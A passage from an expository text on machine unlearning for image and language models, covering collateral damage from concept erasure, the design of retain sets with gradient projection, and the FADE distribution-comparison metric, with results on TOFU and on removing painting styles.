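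Erasing one combination of concepts can damage others. After Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", none of the edited models could draw a blue chair. Accuracy across all the concepts the models should have kept fell from 92% in the original model to 67% with UCE and 53% with SPM, and the losses were larger for concepts closer to the target.

After a concept is erased, the model can leave out one element of a longer prompt and still draw the rest. Amara and colleagues asked for a tiger on a rocky outcrop, with mountains and a blue sky. After MACE had erased "cat", the model drew the mountains and sky but left out the tiger. They used a question-answering model to check whether each element of such prompts appeared in the image. For concepts that should have survived, the average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE and to 67.9 with MACE.

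### Making the retain set more varied

Developers usually try to prevent this damage with a retain set, but a narrow one may protect little. In *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ko, Li and colleagues (2024) propose making the retain set as varied as the material to be forgotten. A language model writes diverse prompts about the target, then rewrites them without any reference to the target. The original image model generates the forget set from the first prompts and the retain set from the rewritten ones. Like paired contexts, this gives the two sets similar surroundings.

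They also change how training combines the two goals. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss and $g_r$ that of the retain loss. If the gradients conflict, so that $g_f \cdot g_r$ is negative, a step that improves one loss can make the other worse. The method removes the conflicting part from each gradient:

$$\delta_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r, \qquad \delta_r = g_r - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f.$$

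Training then moves against $\delta_f + \delta_r$. To a first approximation, a small step in this direction increases neither loss.

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of a varied retain set on a model that generates small images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Their method removed the target class completely with or without the variety. Variety raised accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.2% to 77.1% and improved image quality, with FID falling from 9.8 to 6.5. Sampling equally from all nine classes also worked better than choosing the images most similar to the target, which is evidence against limiting a retain set to similar concepts.

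However, those nine classes were everything else the model could draw, so the retain set left nothing out. No retain set can be that complete for a text-to-image model. On Stable Diffusion, the method removed all detected nudity from the test images and barely changed how well images matched their prompts (0.350, against 0.352 originally and 0.329 after ESD). But this test compared the full method with others, so it doesn't show how much the varied data contributed.

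Cheng and colleagues used SalUn to remove Van Gogh's style while training on a retain set, pictures of 20 objects the model was meant to keep. The edited model still drew sandwiches and butterflies well but got worse at other styles, such as ink art, and at everyday scenes, such as a kitchen. They conclude that a retain set protects only the concepts it lists, which is why MiM-MU does without one.

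A few pictures are not enough to establish that protection always stops there, and a retain set that included other styles might have preserved them. But a retain set, like a list of prompts to forget, can affect unlisted concepts only if its effect spreads from the listed ones. Ko and colleagues' gradient rule has the same limit because it keeps only the measured retain loss from rising.

### Comparing whole distributions

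Tests can miss damage for the same reason, because each checks only a limited set of outputs. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose comparing the unlearned model's whole distribution of outputs with a retain-only model's. Their measure, FADE, is the one on which TILDE came closest to such a model. If $p_r$ is the retain-only model and $p_u$ the unlearned one, then for a prompt *x*,

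$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The first term is large if the retain-only model often gives answers that are very unlikely under the unlearned model, and the second is large if the same is true with the two models swapped. FADE is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

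For language models, Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question from each model and compute their probabilities under both. For diffusion models, they estimate each log ratio from the difference in denoising errors:

$$\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\sum_t w_t\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_u(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_r(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2\Big),$$

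where $y_t$ is the image with noise added up to step *t* and $w_t$ is a fixed weight. The estimate assumes that the bound used in training is about equally far from the true log-probability for both models.

The usual TOFU score, forget quality, relies on fixed answers instead. It measures how likely a model finds a paraphrase of the right answer relative to several wrong answers, and compares the results for the unlearned and retain-only models, with zero as the best score. After gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still repeated the original answer word for word when asked about one author's parents. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

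They then tested five methods on Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU. None brought FADE close to the small distance between retain-only models trained with different random seeds. With NPO and DPO, FADE often levelled off far above that distance. With gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, it rose as training continued. Inverted hinge loss achieved almost perfect forget quality after unlearning 10% of the authors in TOFU, but when asked what one author's father did for a living, the model output "the the the the". Retain-only models produced plausible answers, such as videographer or dermatologist.

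The results for painting styles were similar. The table first gives the percentage of images that lacked Van Gogh's style when the prompt asked for it, then FADE for three styles that Cho and colleagues removed one at a time. The second row compares two retain-only models. SHS, like SalUn, changes the parameters most relevant to the target.

| Model | Van Gogh absent (%) | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
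|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| Retain-only | 99 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 98 | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100 | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26 | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88 | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

Every method left the model further from a retain-only one than it had been before unlearning. Retain-only models responded to "Van Gogh" with a consistent, cool blue style of their own, while ESD and EDiff produced pictures with little style. The classifier counted both responses as successes because it checked only whether the style was Van Gogh's. The missing style could also reveal to a user that someone had removed Van Gogh from the model.

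FADE can be large even when unlearning has removed the concept. Suppose a model must forget that an author's father was a florist, and training teaches it to say "I don't know".

| Answer | Retain-only | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florist | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Dermatologist | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
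| FADE | 0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Unlearning doubles FADE in this example, although the model now almost never reveals the fact. The increase matters if the aim is to undo the effect of the father's data, but much less if it is only to keep his job private. Conversely, a retain-only model such as CommonCanvas would have a FADE close to zero and still draw Mickey Mouse.

Cho and colleagues note that FADE can also measure what else a model has lost, if the prompts concern material the model should have kept. It would detect changes that a classifier misses, such as distorted animals or a narrower range of answers. But someone would still have to choose the prompts and train a retain-only model.
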